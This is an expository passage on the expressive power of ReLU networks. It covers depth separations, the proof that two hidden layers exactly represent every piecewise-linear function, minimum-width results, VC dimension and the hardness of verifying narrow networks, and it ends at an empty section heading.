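Håstad's proof for parity also removes one layer at a time, but Safran's does it by zooming in on a cube that the first layer leaves alone. With 50 inputs, the theorem gives:

| Shallow network | Width it must exceed for an error below 1/24 | Network that computes the function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 11.3 trillion | 2 hidden layers, width 71 million |
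| 2 hidden layers | 5.6 trillion | 3 hidden layers, width 71 million |
| 9 hidden layers | 1.25 trillion | 10 hidden layers, width 71 million |

The required width falls only in proportion to the number of layers, so each extra layer gives nearly the same saving. With these constants, a network with two hidden layers is proven to beat one with a single hidden layer only when there are at least 29 inputs.

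The first row also covers the case missing from the earlier table, a bounded region of inputs with unrestricted weights for the shallow network, which was an open problem from 2019.

### Exponential distances

The cubes have to be extremely small. Shifting their centres prevents more than d of them from lying on one hyperplane, but a hyperplane can still pass very close to another centre, and the cubes must fit within that gap. In the proof, their sides shrink like 2 to a power of order −d³, and with 50 inputs they are narrower than 2<sup>−130,000</sup>.

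The tents inside the cubes are correspondingly steep. Safran stretches the input space to bring the slope down to 1, which moves every input to an exponentially large distance from the origin. Rescaling can avoid either the exponential slope or the exponential distance, but not both. Telgarsky's sawtooth has the same problem in a milder form, since forty folds give a slope of 2<sup>40</sup>.

Ordinary computer arithmetic could not evaluate the function. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 significant binary digits, but locating an input within its cube takes more than 130,000. The theorem settles the mathematical question of whether each extra layer can save exponentially many neurons, but its functions are nothing like those people train networks on.

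It doesn't conflict with the result by Hsu and colleagues either. If we shrink Safran's inputs to fit in their cube, the slope L becomes exponential in d, and so does their bound on the width.

### Why a gentler example would be a breakthrough

Vardi and Shamir had explained in 2020 why such extreme scales might be hard to avoid. They considered functions whose values are at most polynomial in d, with nearly all inputs within a polynomial distance of the origin and no coordinate likely, given the others, to fall in an extremely short interval. Suppose that, under these conditions, polynomial-width networks with some larger fixed number of hidden layers can approximate a function that those with h ≥ 3 hidden layers cannot. Then threshold circuits with h − 2 hidden layers are also weaker than threshold circuits of some larger fixed depth.

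The proof turns a deep ReLU network into a threshold circuit. It first rounds every input to a grid with polynomially fine spacing. Rounding can change the output a lot where the network is very steep, but few inputs fall in such places. As one input varies, the output has only polynomially many straight pieces, and clipping keeps it between −B and B, so a piece with slope s is at most 2B/s long. With B = 1 and a thousand pieces, those steeper than a billion have a total length of at most 0.000002.

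The rounded inputs have few binary digits, and the proof shows that the weights don't need many either. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can therefore carry out the network's additions and multiplications digit by digit. A few extra layers convert the inputs to binary and the result back into a number. If a circuit with h − 2 hidden layers could always replace the deeper one, the construction would fit into a ReLU network with h hidden layers, and the function would not be hard for such networks.

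| Hidden layers of the shallower ReLU network | Threshold circuits that a gap would prove weaker than deeper ones |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 1 hidden layer, unrestricted weights |
| 4 | 2 hidden layers |
| 5 or more | 3 or more hidden layers |

All of these circuit problems are open. From three hidden layers on, the natural-proofs obstacle also applies. Krishnan and Mossel noted in June 2026 that nobody has strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits with two hidden layers. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, the best known lower bound for a specific function on n bits is of order n<sup>1/4</sup> neurons for sigmoid networks of any depth. Ignoring constants, that is about 32 neurons for a million bits.

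Safran's theorem avoids the obstacle because all its inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Shrinking them doesn't satisfy Vardi and Shamir's conditions, because the inputs then crowd into extremely short intervals. Rounding them to a polynomially fine grid would move every point of a tiny cube to the same place and erase the tent inside it. A much finer grid wouldn't help, because reading off thousands of binary digits of a number requires a function with exponentially many pieces, which a network of fixed depth and polynomial width cannot produce.

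Allowing the deeper network's number of layers to grow with d doesn't make the problem easier. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) studied functions with slope at most polynomial in d that a computer can evaluate in exponential time, a very weak requirement, in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*. Proving that networks with three hidden layers and polynomial width cannot approximate one such function, whether or not any deeper network can, would show that small threshold circuits with one hidden layer cannot solve some problem solvable in exponential time, which is also an open question.

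Both conditions matter. If the slope can be exponential, Telgarsky's sawtooth is already an example. Without the condition on computing time, a counting argument like the one with the pyramids shows that there is a function of slope 1 that no network of polynomial size can approximate well if its weights have polynomially many digits, but the argument doesn't identify the function.

A gentle example might still be possible in one case, the gap between two and three hidden layers. Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not cover networks with two hidden layers, so proving an exponential gap there under their conditions would not, as far as Safran knows, solve any major circuit problem. He suggests trying this case first, to find out whether the exponential distances are necessary. The target could not be a radial function under a radial distribution, since two hidden layers are already enough for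 those.

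## Can a shallow network represent every function a deep one can?

Safran's hierarchy limits the number of neurons. Suppose instead that a network can have any number of neurons but must equal its target function at every input. Universal approximation doesn't settle this case, because a network can approximate a function as closely as we like without ever equalling it. Until October 2026, nobody knew whether two hidden layers were enough for every piecewise-linear function or whether some functions needed a hundred.

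### Why the maximum decides the question

The question comes down to a single function. In 2005 Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved that every piecewise-linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 linear functions (plus constants). The median of three numbers, for example, is

median(x, y, z) = max(x, y) + max(x, z) + max(y, z) − 2·max(x, y, z)

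For 2, 9 and 5 this gives 9 + 5 + 9 − 18 = 5.

A network can compute all the terms in parallel. The linear functions inside each maximum become part of the first layer's weighted sums, and the output layer adds up the results. So if k hidden layers can compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers, k hidden layers can represent every piecewise-linear function of d inputs. This means that no such function needs more hidden layers than the maximum, which is itself piecewise-linear.

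The knockout tournament takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, for n numbers. That is two layers for four numbers and three for five to eight.

### Three numbers need two layers

A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can't compute the maximum of three numbers, however wide the layer is. If it could, setting one of the numbers to zero would give a network with one hidden layer for max(0, x, y). This function has three flat pieces, which meet along three creases that start at the origin. One crease runs along the half of the diagonal x = y where both inputs are positive. The function is zero around the other half, where both inputs are negative, so it has no crease there. But the creases of a network with one hidden layer run along whole lines, so it can't compute this function.

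A neuron in a single hidden layer bends the function along an entire straight line, by the same amount everywhere on it. If several neurons share a line, their bends may cancel, but the total is still the same all along the line. A sum of such neurons therefore cannot have a crease that stops at the origin.

Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu proved this in 2017, but they overlooked neurons whose creases lie on the same line and cancel. Safran (2026) repaired this gap in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*.

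### The conjecture and its counterexample

In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that the tournament is optimal, meaning that no network can compute the maximum of n numbers with fewer than log₂ n hidden layers. The first open case was five numbers, for which the tournament takes three hidden layers.

Several partial results supported the conjecture. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved it in 2023 for networks whose weights are whole numbers. Hertrich and his coauthors had already shown, with a computer's help, that two layers can't compute the maximum of five numbers if neurons may bend only where two of the inputs are equal, which are the only places the maximum itself can bend.

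Then Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers. Their formula is

2·max = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄

Each of the nine terms is the maximum of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and the extra candidates in this table. The last column gives the values for the inputs (7, 1, 5, 4, 3).

| Term | Extra candidates | Value |
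|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 2x₁, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₄ | 14 |
| P₂ | 2x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₂ + x₄ | 9 |
| P₃ | 2x₃, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃ | 12 |
| P₄ | 2x₄, x₁ + x₄, x₂ + x₄ | 11 |
| Q | none | 9 |
| R₁₃ | x₁ + x₃ | 12 |
| R₁₄ | x₁ + x₄ | 11 |
| R₂₃ | x₂ + x₃ | 9 |
| R₂₄ | x₂ + x₄ | 9 |

The sum is 55 − 41 = 14, which is twice the maximum.

Two layers are enough for each term. For P₁, the first layer computes max(x₁, x₃), max(x₁, x₄) and max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂). The second layer adds the first two and takes the larger of that sum and the third.

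The formula works whichever input is largest. If x₅ is the largest, no sum of two inputs exceeds 2x₅, so all nine terms equal 2x₅ and the total is (5 − 4)·2x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs, as they do in the table: P₂ with R₂₃, P₃ with R₁₃, P₄ with R₁₄, and Q with R₂₄. The formula treats x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ symmetrically, so the same argument applies when x₂, x₃ or x₄ is the largest.

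The partial results don't apply to the formula for two reasons. It divides by 2, so its weights aren't all whole numbers. Its neurons also bend in places where the maximum doesn't, such as where 2x₅ = x₁ + x₂, and these extra bends cancel in the total.

Bakaev and colleagues applied the formula repeatedly inside larger maxima to compute the maximum of n numbers in log₃(n − 2) + 1 hidden layers, rounded up. They compare this to Volker Strassen's work on matrix multiplication. He saved one of the eight multiplications in the smallest case, then repeated the trick to get a faster method for matrices of every size.

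### Searching by computer

In 2026 *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended the two-layer result from five numbers to ten and, in a later version, to twelve. The method uses all functions of the form "the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima", up to a certain length, as building blocks and looks for a weighted sum of them that equals the maximum.

The order of the inputs doesn't affect their maximum, so the search sums each block over all orders of the inputs and then only has to check sorted inputs. On these, each pairwise maximum in the first layer is the later of its two inputs, so each block reduces to a linear function plus some ReLU terms. The weights must make the ReLU terms cancel and the linear functions add up to the last input, which is the maximum. These conditions form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions.

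Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently solved similar systems for five to eight numbers. The system for eight numbers had 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns. They could not solve the systems for nine and ten numbers with the computing time they had.

Substituting the twelve-number network into deeper ones raised the largest maximum that each depth was known to compute:

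| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | *Shallower ReLU Network Representations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

By these numbers, the required depth is still a multiple of log n. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations* conjectured that two layers always suffice, the opposite extreme from the 2021 conjecture. In August, Wang and Basu still called it "completely open" whether any constant number of layers would suffice.

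### Two hidden layers are always enough

In October 2026 Brunck and colleagues proved the new conjecture, so two hidden layers can represent every piecewise-linear function exactly.

The proof represents functions as shapes. The candidates in max(0, x, y) have the coefficients (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the corners of a triangle. Adding a candidate from inside the triangle, such as (x + y)/3, never changes the maximum, so the triangle determines the function. Similarly, the maximum of four numbers corresponds to a tetrahedron, and the maximum of n numbers to a simplex, the shape with n corners in n − 1 dimensions.

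Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one function's shape to every point of the other's. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) correspond to two line segments, and their sum to a square. Taking the larger of two functions corresponds to joining their shapes, which means taking the smallest convex shape that contains both. One hidden layer therefore makes sums of segments, such as parallelograms and their higher-dimensional versions, parallelepipeds. A second layer can join two of these. Brunck and colleagues need only the simplest kind of join, between a parallelepiped and a single point, which makes a pyramid. The output layer can add and subtract the results, so the task is to build a simplex by adding and subtracting pyramids.

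Cutting shapes helps because it takes no extra layers. If we cut the square along its diagonal into two triangles, the corresponding functions satisfy

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(x + y) = max(0, x, x + y) + max(0, y, x + y)

The square and the cut are on the left, and the two triangles are on the right. The cut has one dimension fewer than the triangles. A lower-dimensional shape corresponds to a combination of maxima of fewer numbers, and if we prove the result from small n to large, we will already know that two layers can compute those. So the pyramids only have to match the simplex up to lower-dimensional leftovers.

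The more concrete of the paper's two proofs runs as follows:

1. Enlarge the simplex n times and centre it at zero, so that the coordinates of every point add up to zero and none is below −1.
2. Cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. For n = 3 this cuts a triangle with nine times the original area into three copies of the original and three parallelograms, each twice as large. For any n, the pieces with exactly one negative coordinate are n copies of the original simplex. Every other piece is a sum of lower-dimensional simplices, so it is a leftover.
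3. Take n!·2<sup>n−2</sup> pyramids with their apexes at zero, and count some of them positively and others negatively. Almost everywhere in the enlarged simplex, the signed count of pyramids covering a point depends only on the number s of its positive coordinates. It is s!(n − 1 − s)!, with a plus sign if s is odd and a minus sign if it is even.
4. In each copy of the original simplex, s is n − 1, so the count is (n − 1)!, up to sign. The n copies together give n! times the original. Dividing by n! leaves the maximum, apart from leftovers.

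To prove step 3, Brunck and colleagues treat the coordinates of a point as steps of a walk towards a target level. All contributions cancel except those from walks that step up whenever they are below the target and down whenever they are above it. For five numbers, the construction has 960 pyramids, not counting what is needed for the leftovers.

The researchers devised the overall strategy, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases with them and proposed the concrete constructions behind steps 3 and 4. The model then wrote a version of the proof that Lean checked. Tallavarjula and Rastegar proved the theorem at about the same time.

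### Why the weights must be fractions

The division by n! reflects a real restriction on which weights can work. Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert had shown in 2025 that if a prime p divides none of the denominators of a network's weights, then K hidden layers can compute the maximum of at most p<sup>K</sup> numbers.

With whole-number weights we can take p = 2, so two hidden layers can compute the maximum of at most four numbers, the same limit as the tournament. More generally, K hidden layers with whole-number weights can compute the maximum of n numbers exactly when n ≤ 2<sup>K</sup> (Myrisiotis, 2026, *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*). The 2021 conjecture is therefore true for whole-number weights.

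The proof relies on volume. The simplex for five numbers has four dimensions and a volume of 1/24. With whole-number weights, every pyramid has corners with whole-number coordinates, so a four-dimensional pyramid over a parallelepiped has a volume of m/4 for some whole number m. That equals 6m/24, an even multiple of the simplex's volume. The other four-dimensional shapes that two layers can make also have volumes that are even multiples of the simplex's. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved that adding and subtracting such shapes never produces the simplex.

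For larger n, the denominators have to include every prime whose square is less than n. With 1,024 numbers and two layers, those are the eleven primes from 2 to 31, whose product is about 200 billion. Dividing by n! puts all of these primes in the denominators.

This applies to real computers, which store weights as whole numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two. Because 3 never divides such a denominator, a network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights cannot exactly compute the maximum of ten or more numbers, even if the computer does all its arithmetic without rounding. With such weights, the depth needed to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly grows like log₃ n. The construction of Bakaev and colleagues uses only powers of two in its denominators and comes within one layer of this limit. Rounding thirds and sevenths to the nearest floating-point number gives a network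 with two hidden layers that only approximates the maximum.

### What two layers cost for the maximum

If weights can be any fraction, a network with two hidden layers can represent every function that a deeper one can, and the remaining reason to add layers is efficiency.

The explicit network in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, by Jakob Paul Zimmermann, gives an idea of that cost. Suppose we go along a list of inputs a, b, c and compute

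c + ReLU(b − c) + ReLU(a − b)

For (5, 3, 2) this gives 5, the maximum, but for (1, 0, 2) it gives 3 instead of 2. Zimmermann uses many such expressions. In each one, the differences follow a path through some of the inputs, and the other inputs attach to the path like legs. He therefore calls the construction the Caterpillar Net. A signed average over all caterpillars cancels the excess, again apart from lower-dimensional leftovers.

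His formulas for the widths of the two layers give the following numbers, next to a tournament that spends three neurons on each match and two on carrying an unmatched number forward:

| Numbers | Tournament | Caterpillar, first layer | Caterpillar, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 neurons in 3 layers | 16 | 9,702 |
| 6 | 17 neurons in 3 layers | 22 | 315,872 |
| 10 | 31 neurons in 4 layers | 56 | about 1.25 trillion |

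The caterpillar widths are upper limits and can be far larger than needed. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network that computes the maximum of six numbers with two hidden layers of widths 17 and 41.

Lower limits on network size are much harder to find. Safran's January paper proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d numbers. For 1,024 numbers, one of the layers needs at least 130,815 neurons, while the ten-layer tournament uses 3,069 in total.

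The proof merges the first layer into the second. A preliminary step, which at most doubles the width, ensures that every first-layer neuron depends on at least two inputs. We then draw a dot for each input and join every pair of dots with a line. For each neuron, we pick two inputs it depends on and erase the line between them. By a theorem of graph theory, if there are fewer than about d²/4 neurons, three dots remain that are all joined to one another. Every neuron therefore depends on at least one input outside this trio. If we make all the outside inputs very negative, they alone determine whether each neuron is on or off, so the first layer becomes linear. That leaves one hidden layer to compute the maximum of the trio, which is impossible.

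Applying this repeatedly, with larger groups than trios, gives a bound for h hidden layers:

width ≥ 0.1·d<sup>1 + 1/(2<sup>h−1</sup> − 1)</sup>

The exponent is 2 for two layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. The bound holds when d is much larger than h (at least 65,536 for three layers).

The number of first-layer neurons that a two-layer network needs to compute the maximum of n numbers is known almost exactly. For 1,024 numbers, *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* cites a bound by Shunqi Lu that requires 522,411, and the Caterpillar Net uses 524,801. For the second layer, Zimmermann has no lower bound that grows with n, so nobody has ruled out a small two-layer network for the maximum. But Myrisiotis notes that the existing two-layer constructions are not known to have a total size, counting the digits of the weights, that is polynomial in n. With slightly more depth, of order log n / log log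 n layers, he constructs networks of polynomial total size.

### An exponential cost on the cube

For a different function, Safran proved that the number of neurons a network with two hidden layers needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. His August paper constructs, for every d ≥ 3, a function on the cube [−1, 1]<sup>d</sup> with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 2√d. A network with three hidden layers can compute it with widths of order d<sup>4</sup>, then 2d, then 1. Any network with two hidden layers that equals it on the cube needs at least 2<sup>d−1</sup>/d neurons in its first layer, which is about 11 trillion for 50 inputs. When Safran wrote the paper, nobody knew whether such a two-layer network existed, but the theorem of Brunck and colleagues now guarantees that one does.

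The construction starts from

t(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂| − … − |x<sub>d</sub>|)

which is a peak of height 1 that slopes down to zero. Consider the points where the first d − 1 coordinates are all 1/(d − 1) or −1/(d − 1) and the last is zero. With three inputs these are the four points (±½, ±½, 0), and in general there are 2<sup>d−1</sup> of them. At each one, the crease along x<sub>d</sub> = 0 runs into the edge of the peak and stops. A network with one hidden layer can't produce a crease that stops, so it can't equal t near any of these points.

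A network with two hidden layers must therefore have a first-layer neuron that switches on or off exactly at each such point. Otherwise the first layer would be linear near the point and would merge with the second, leaving one hidden layer. While all the points have x<sub>d</sub> = 0, a single neuron that switches there is enough for all of them. Safran therefore shifts the points slightly, as he did with the centres of the tiny cubes in his hierarchy, so that no neuron's boundary passes through more than d of them. This forces the first layer to have at least 2<sup>d−1</sup>/d neurons. The deeper network uses its extra layer to undo the shifts.

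Unlike the functions in the hierarchy, this one has no exponentially steep slopes or distant inputs. The trade-off is that the lower bound applies only to exact equality. Without the shifts, the function is t, which a network with two hidden layers computes with 2d + 1 neurons, or 101 for 50 inputs. Since the shifts are small and the slope is moderate, that network comes close to the shifted function, which would take 11 trillion neurons to match exactly.

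## Can width replace depth, or depth replace width?

A network with fewer layers can need exponentially more width to represent the same function. Adding layers to a network of fixed width can also make up for the limited width, but only if that width is above a minimum that depends on the number of inputs.

### The least width

If a network has d inputs but only d − 1 neurons in its first hidden layer, no amount of depth can recover the information that layer loses. The layer computes d − 1 weighted sums of the inputs, so the input can move in some direction without changing any of them. Later layers receive only these sums, so the network's output doesn't change either. With two inputs and one neuron, for example, the output is constant along parallel lines. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, give the squared distance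 from the origin as a function that such a network cannot approximate.

A width of d is not enough either, if the error has to be small at every input. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that with one output the least width is exactly d + 1. Their example is the squared distance from the centre of the unit cube, which is 0 at the centre and ¼ on the sphere of radius ½. Suppose a network of width d came within less than 1/16 of it everywhere, and consider the smaller sphere where the target is ⅛. There are two cases:

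- Every neuron in every layer is on at every point of the smaller sphere. The region where all neurons are on is convex, so it also contains the centre, and the network is linear there. Its value at the centre then lies between its values on the sphere. But those are all above 1/16, and the value at the centre has to be below 1/16.
- Some neuron is off at some point of the smaller sphere. With only d neurons per layer, each neuron that is off loses a direction, and Hanin and Sellke show that the network then keeps the same value along an unbroken path from that point to infinity. The path crosses the outer sphere, where the target is ¼ instead of ⅛, so the network is wrong by at least 1/16 at one end or the other.

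Adding one neuron per layer removes the problem. In Hanin and Sellke's construction, d neurons carry the inputs forward unchanged and the extra one keeps a running estimate y. Each layer can replace y with either the larger or the smaller of y and a linear function ℓ(x). For example, max(y, ℓ) = ℓ + ReLU(y − ℓ). The estimate starts as a constant that is accurate near one point. Each later pair of layers extends the accurate region to a small neighbouring patch, using a lower and an upper linear bound that keep the estimate near the target's value there and are too loose elsewhere to add much error.

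The number of patches grows exponentially with d, so the curse of dimensionality remains. For ten inputs, a slope of 1 and an error of 0.01, the construction uses about 10<sup>22</sup> layers, ignoring constants.

For average error, the least width is slightly different. With d inputs and m outputs, the exact results for ReLU networks are:

| Error | Inputs | Least width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
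| Worst-case, one output | bounded region | d + 1 | Hanin and Sellke |
| Average | bounded region | the largest of d, m and 2 | Kim and colleagues |
| Average | the whole space | the larger of d + 1 and m | Park and colleagues |

*Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) shows that a width of 785 is enough for a network that turns one 28 × 28 image into another, if the error is averaged over inputs. Earlier constructions needed a width of at least 1,568 because they kept all the inputs and outputs side by side. The new construction packs the inputs into the digits of a single number, uses it to look up another number that encodes the outputs, and unpacks that number. The saving doesn't always carry over to worst-case error. With one input and two outputs, a width of 2 is enough for average error, but worst-case error requires 3.

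These limits hardly depend on the activation function. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that worst-case approximation needs a width of at least d + 1 for every continuous activation that never changes direction, which includes ReLU and the sigmoid. The limits do depend on how the layers connect, and many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer. Hanin and Sellke point out that if every layer can read the original input and send its result straight to the output, one neuron per layer is enough, because each layer can compute one neuron of a single wide layer.

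Residual networks use a more restricted kind of skip connection, in which each block adds a correction to a running list of numbers. Zhou, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks*, proved that when error is measured on average, the list must be at least as long as the input or the output, whichever is longer, but each block needs only one neuron to compute its correction.

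### Rebuilding a wide network as a narrow one

Universal approximation is about arbitrary functions. A fairer way to compare width and depth is to take a function that a wide network of moderate size already computes and find how large a narrow network must be to match it. Pu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, posed this as an open problem. They proved that the narrow network must sometimes be much deeper. For example, networks of width 1,000 with up to 101 hidden layers cannot match some networks with two hidden layers of 20,000 neurons, if the weights have a fixed limit. But the narrow networks have only about 100 million weights, against 400 million in the wide one, so the result doesn't show that a narrow network needs more weights.

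Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that depth can replace width. For any ReLU network with L hidden layers and d-dimensional inputs, a network of width 5d (or 10, if that is larger) can come as close to its output as we like on all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs, using only about L times as many weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the inputs come from a bounded region with no extreme concentrations of probability.

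The narrow network does one multiplication at a time. Suppose a layer of the wide network outputs 0.31, 0.75 and 0.02. The narrow network stores all three as the single number 0.317502. To compute a neuron of the next layer, it reads off the first two digits, multiplies them by the corresponding weight, adds the result to a running total, and moves on to the next two digits. After applying the ReLU, it writes the result into the digits of a new number and starts on the next neuron. The real construction uses binary digits and reads them with the folds of the sawtooth. A layer with N² weights becomes a chain of roughly N² steps. The extra factor of L appears because errors can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs more digits per number.

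Depth can replace width, but there is no similar guarantee that width can replace depth, because Safran proved that a network with even one fewer hidden layer can need exponentially many neurons.

The number of weights doesn't measure how long a network takes to run, though. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has about nine million weights but runs in ten steps, and a computer can do most of the work within each step in parallel. The narrow network that copies it needs on the order of 100 million steps, one after another.

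Vardi and colleagues also give a narrow network that exactly copies a wide one at every input. It repeatedly recomputes the neurons of the early layers, so its depth grows like (2N)<sup>L</sup>, where N is the width of the wide network and L is its number of hidden layers. Copying one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons takes about 2,000 layers, and copying two takes about four million.

### Capacity per weight

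A network of width N with L hidden layers has about N²L weights, so doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. To compare how much each change expands the range of functions the network can represent, we need a measure of capacity.

The usual measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three corners of a square, but they can't produce the exclusive-or labelling of all four corners, and no other set of four points works either.

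Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W. With the same number of weights, a network with ten times as many layers can therefore have roughly ten times the VC dimension. By contrast, the VC dimension of networks of threshold gates is of order W log W at any depth.

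The proof of the lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction. To store a table of labels with 1,000 rows and 50 columns, the network encodes each row as the 50 binary digits of a single weight, instead of using one weight per label. The first layer selects the weight for the right row, and later layers extract its digits until they reach the right column. More layers can read more digits, so each weight can store more labels.

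The same technique lets deep networks memorise data with few weights. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) showed that a network of width N and depth L can fit any labels on P points if N²L² is of order P, ignoring logarithms, provided the points aren't extremely close together. For a million points, N·L must be about 1,000, ignoring constants. A network of width 100 with 10 layers has about 100,000 weights, and one of width 10 with 100 layers has about 10,000, whereas a standard construction with one hidden layer uses two million. But if the distances between points shrink exponentially with P, the network needs about as many weights as points, however deep it is.

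Hernández and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, show that a network of width 2, rather than d + 1, can memorise any finite set of inputs, because one weighted sum can give each input a different value. At this width, memorising sixty thousand images in ten classes would take at most 120,039 layers.

### A budget of a million weights

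For smooth functions, the exact trade-off between width and depth has been known only since October 2026. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, considered all functions of d inputs on the unit cube with s derivatives, all bounded by 1. Networks of width of order N and depth of order L can approximate every such function with a worst-case error of order

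(N²L² log N)<sup>−s/d</sup>

and no network of that size can do better for all of them, unless its weights grow faster than any power of N. Width and depth enter almost symmetrically. Doubling either one improves the error by about the same factor, but doubling the depth costs half as many weights.

Suppose we have a million weights, so that N²L is a million, and want to approximate functions with two derivatives. Leaving out all constants, the formula gives:

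| Width | Hidden layers | Error, 4 inputs | Error, 20 inputs | Binary digits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 460 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.000007 | 0.09 | 23,000 |

With four inputs, the deepest network has about one-thirtieth the error of the widest. With 20 inputs, it only halves the error, because the exponent s/d falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

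The drawback, shown in the last column, is that each weight has to store about L log N yes-or-no choices. Approximating all these functions to within ε takes about ε<sup>−d/s</sup> such choices, as in the earlier count with pyramids. Here that comes to N²L² log N choices, spread over N²L weights.

### Very precise weights

For smooth functions in general, the advantage of depth here comes mostly from storing information in the digits of the weights. If each weight has 32 binary digits, a million weights hold 32 million digits however we arrange them in layers. For functions with four inputs and two derivatives, this means the error can't go below about 0.0002, which the network with four hidden layers already reaches.

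Nagler's weights are never larger than 1 in size. This doesn't answer the objection, because small weights can still have many digits, but it does fix the problem of steepness. A network that reads the first binary digit after the point has to be very steep between neighbours such as 0.0111 and 0.1000, where that digit changes, and steeper still for longer strings.

Nagler stores digits in base 3 or higher and leaves one possible digit unused, a device from earlier work. In base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1, every number that starts with 0 is at most 1/6 and every number that starts with 1 is at least 1/3. The expression

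ReLU(6t − 1) − ReLU(6t − 2)

then reads the first digit of t with a slope of 6, however many digits follow. For t = 0.1011 in base 3, which is about 0.383, it gives 1. Multiplying t by 3 and subtracting 1 leaves 0.011, about 0.148, for which the expression gives 0, and so on.

The weights of Vardi and colleagues' narrow network can also be exponentially large. They can reduce every weight to at most 2, but this multiplies the number of weights by about N·L. If they keep the smaller network, each weight needs up to about N·L digits, or 10,000 for the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons. They left open whether a narrow copy could need fewer digits in total.

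The objection doesn't apply to every saving from depth. The deep network that squares a number repeats the same fold, using weights such as 2 and −4 that hold almost no information. Its advantage comes from a pattern in x² that it can reuse, and a typical smooth function has no such pattern.

### What width four can do

If numbers can have as many digits as we like, very little width is enough for general computation. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks with four inputs, four outputs and a width of 4, feeding each network's output back in as its next input. They proved that for every Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, some such network reproduces the machine's computation exactly. Repeating the network moves the computation forward in time. One of the four numbers stores the tape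 to the left of the machine's current position, the second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third is working space. The fourth becomes positive, and stays positive, if the network reads a digit that isn't a valid symbol.

This makes it hard to verify narrow networks, which means checking whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given forbidden region. For these repeated networks, with no limit on the number of repetitions, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it. For a single pass through a network of width 4, it is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

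Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification remains hard even for a network with only one input between 0 and 1. They encode each possible answer to a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. A subnetwork of width 2 outputs zero only very close to these 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, and further layers test the clauses of the puzzle one by one. Finding an input that makes the final output zero then amounts to solving the puzzle. Verification is easy at width 1, where the output can only rise or only fall as the input grows. Whether it is easy or hard at widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

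The problem is difficult because depth allows exponentially many straight pieces. With one input and a fixed number of layers, a computer could check every piece.

The undecidability result, unlike the one-input result, requires numbers of unlimited length. Four 32-bit numbers can take at most 2<sup>128</sup> combinations of values, so a network that stores its state in them must eventually repeat a state, and a computer could in principle simulate the network until it does.

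## Which kinds of function benefit from depth?

Researchers designed most of the functions so far used to separate deep networks from shallow ones specifically for the proofs, including sawtooths, shells of alternating sign, and tents inside tiny cubes. Functions that people want to compute in practice may benefit from depth because many of them consist of small steps that each use only a few numbers.

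### A tree over eight inputs

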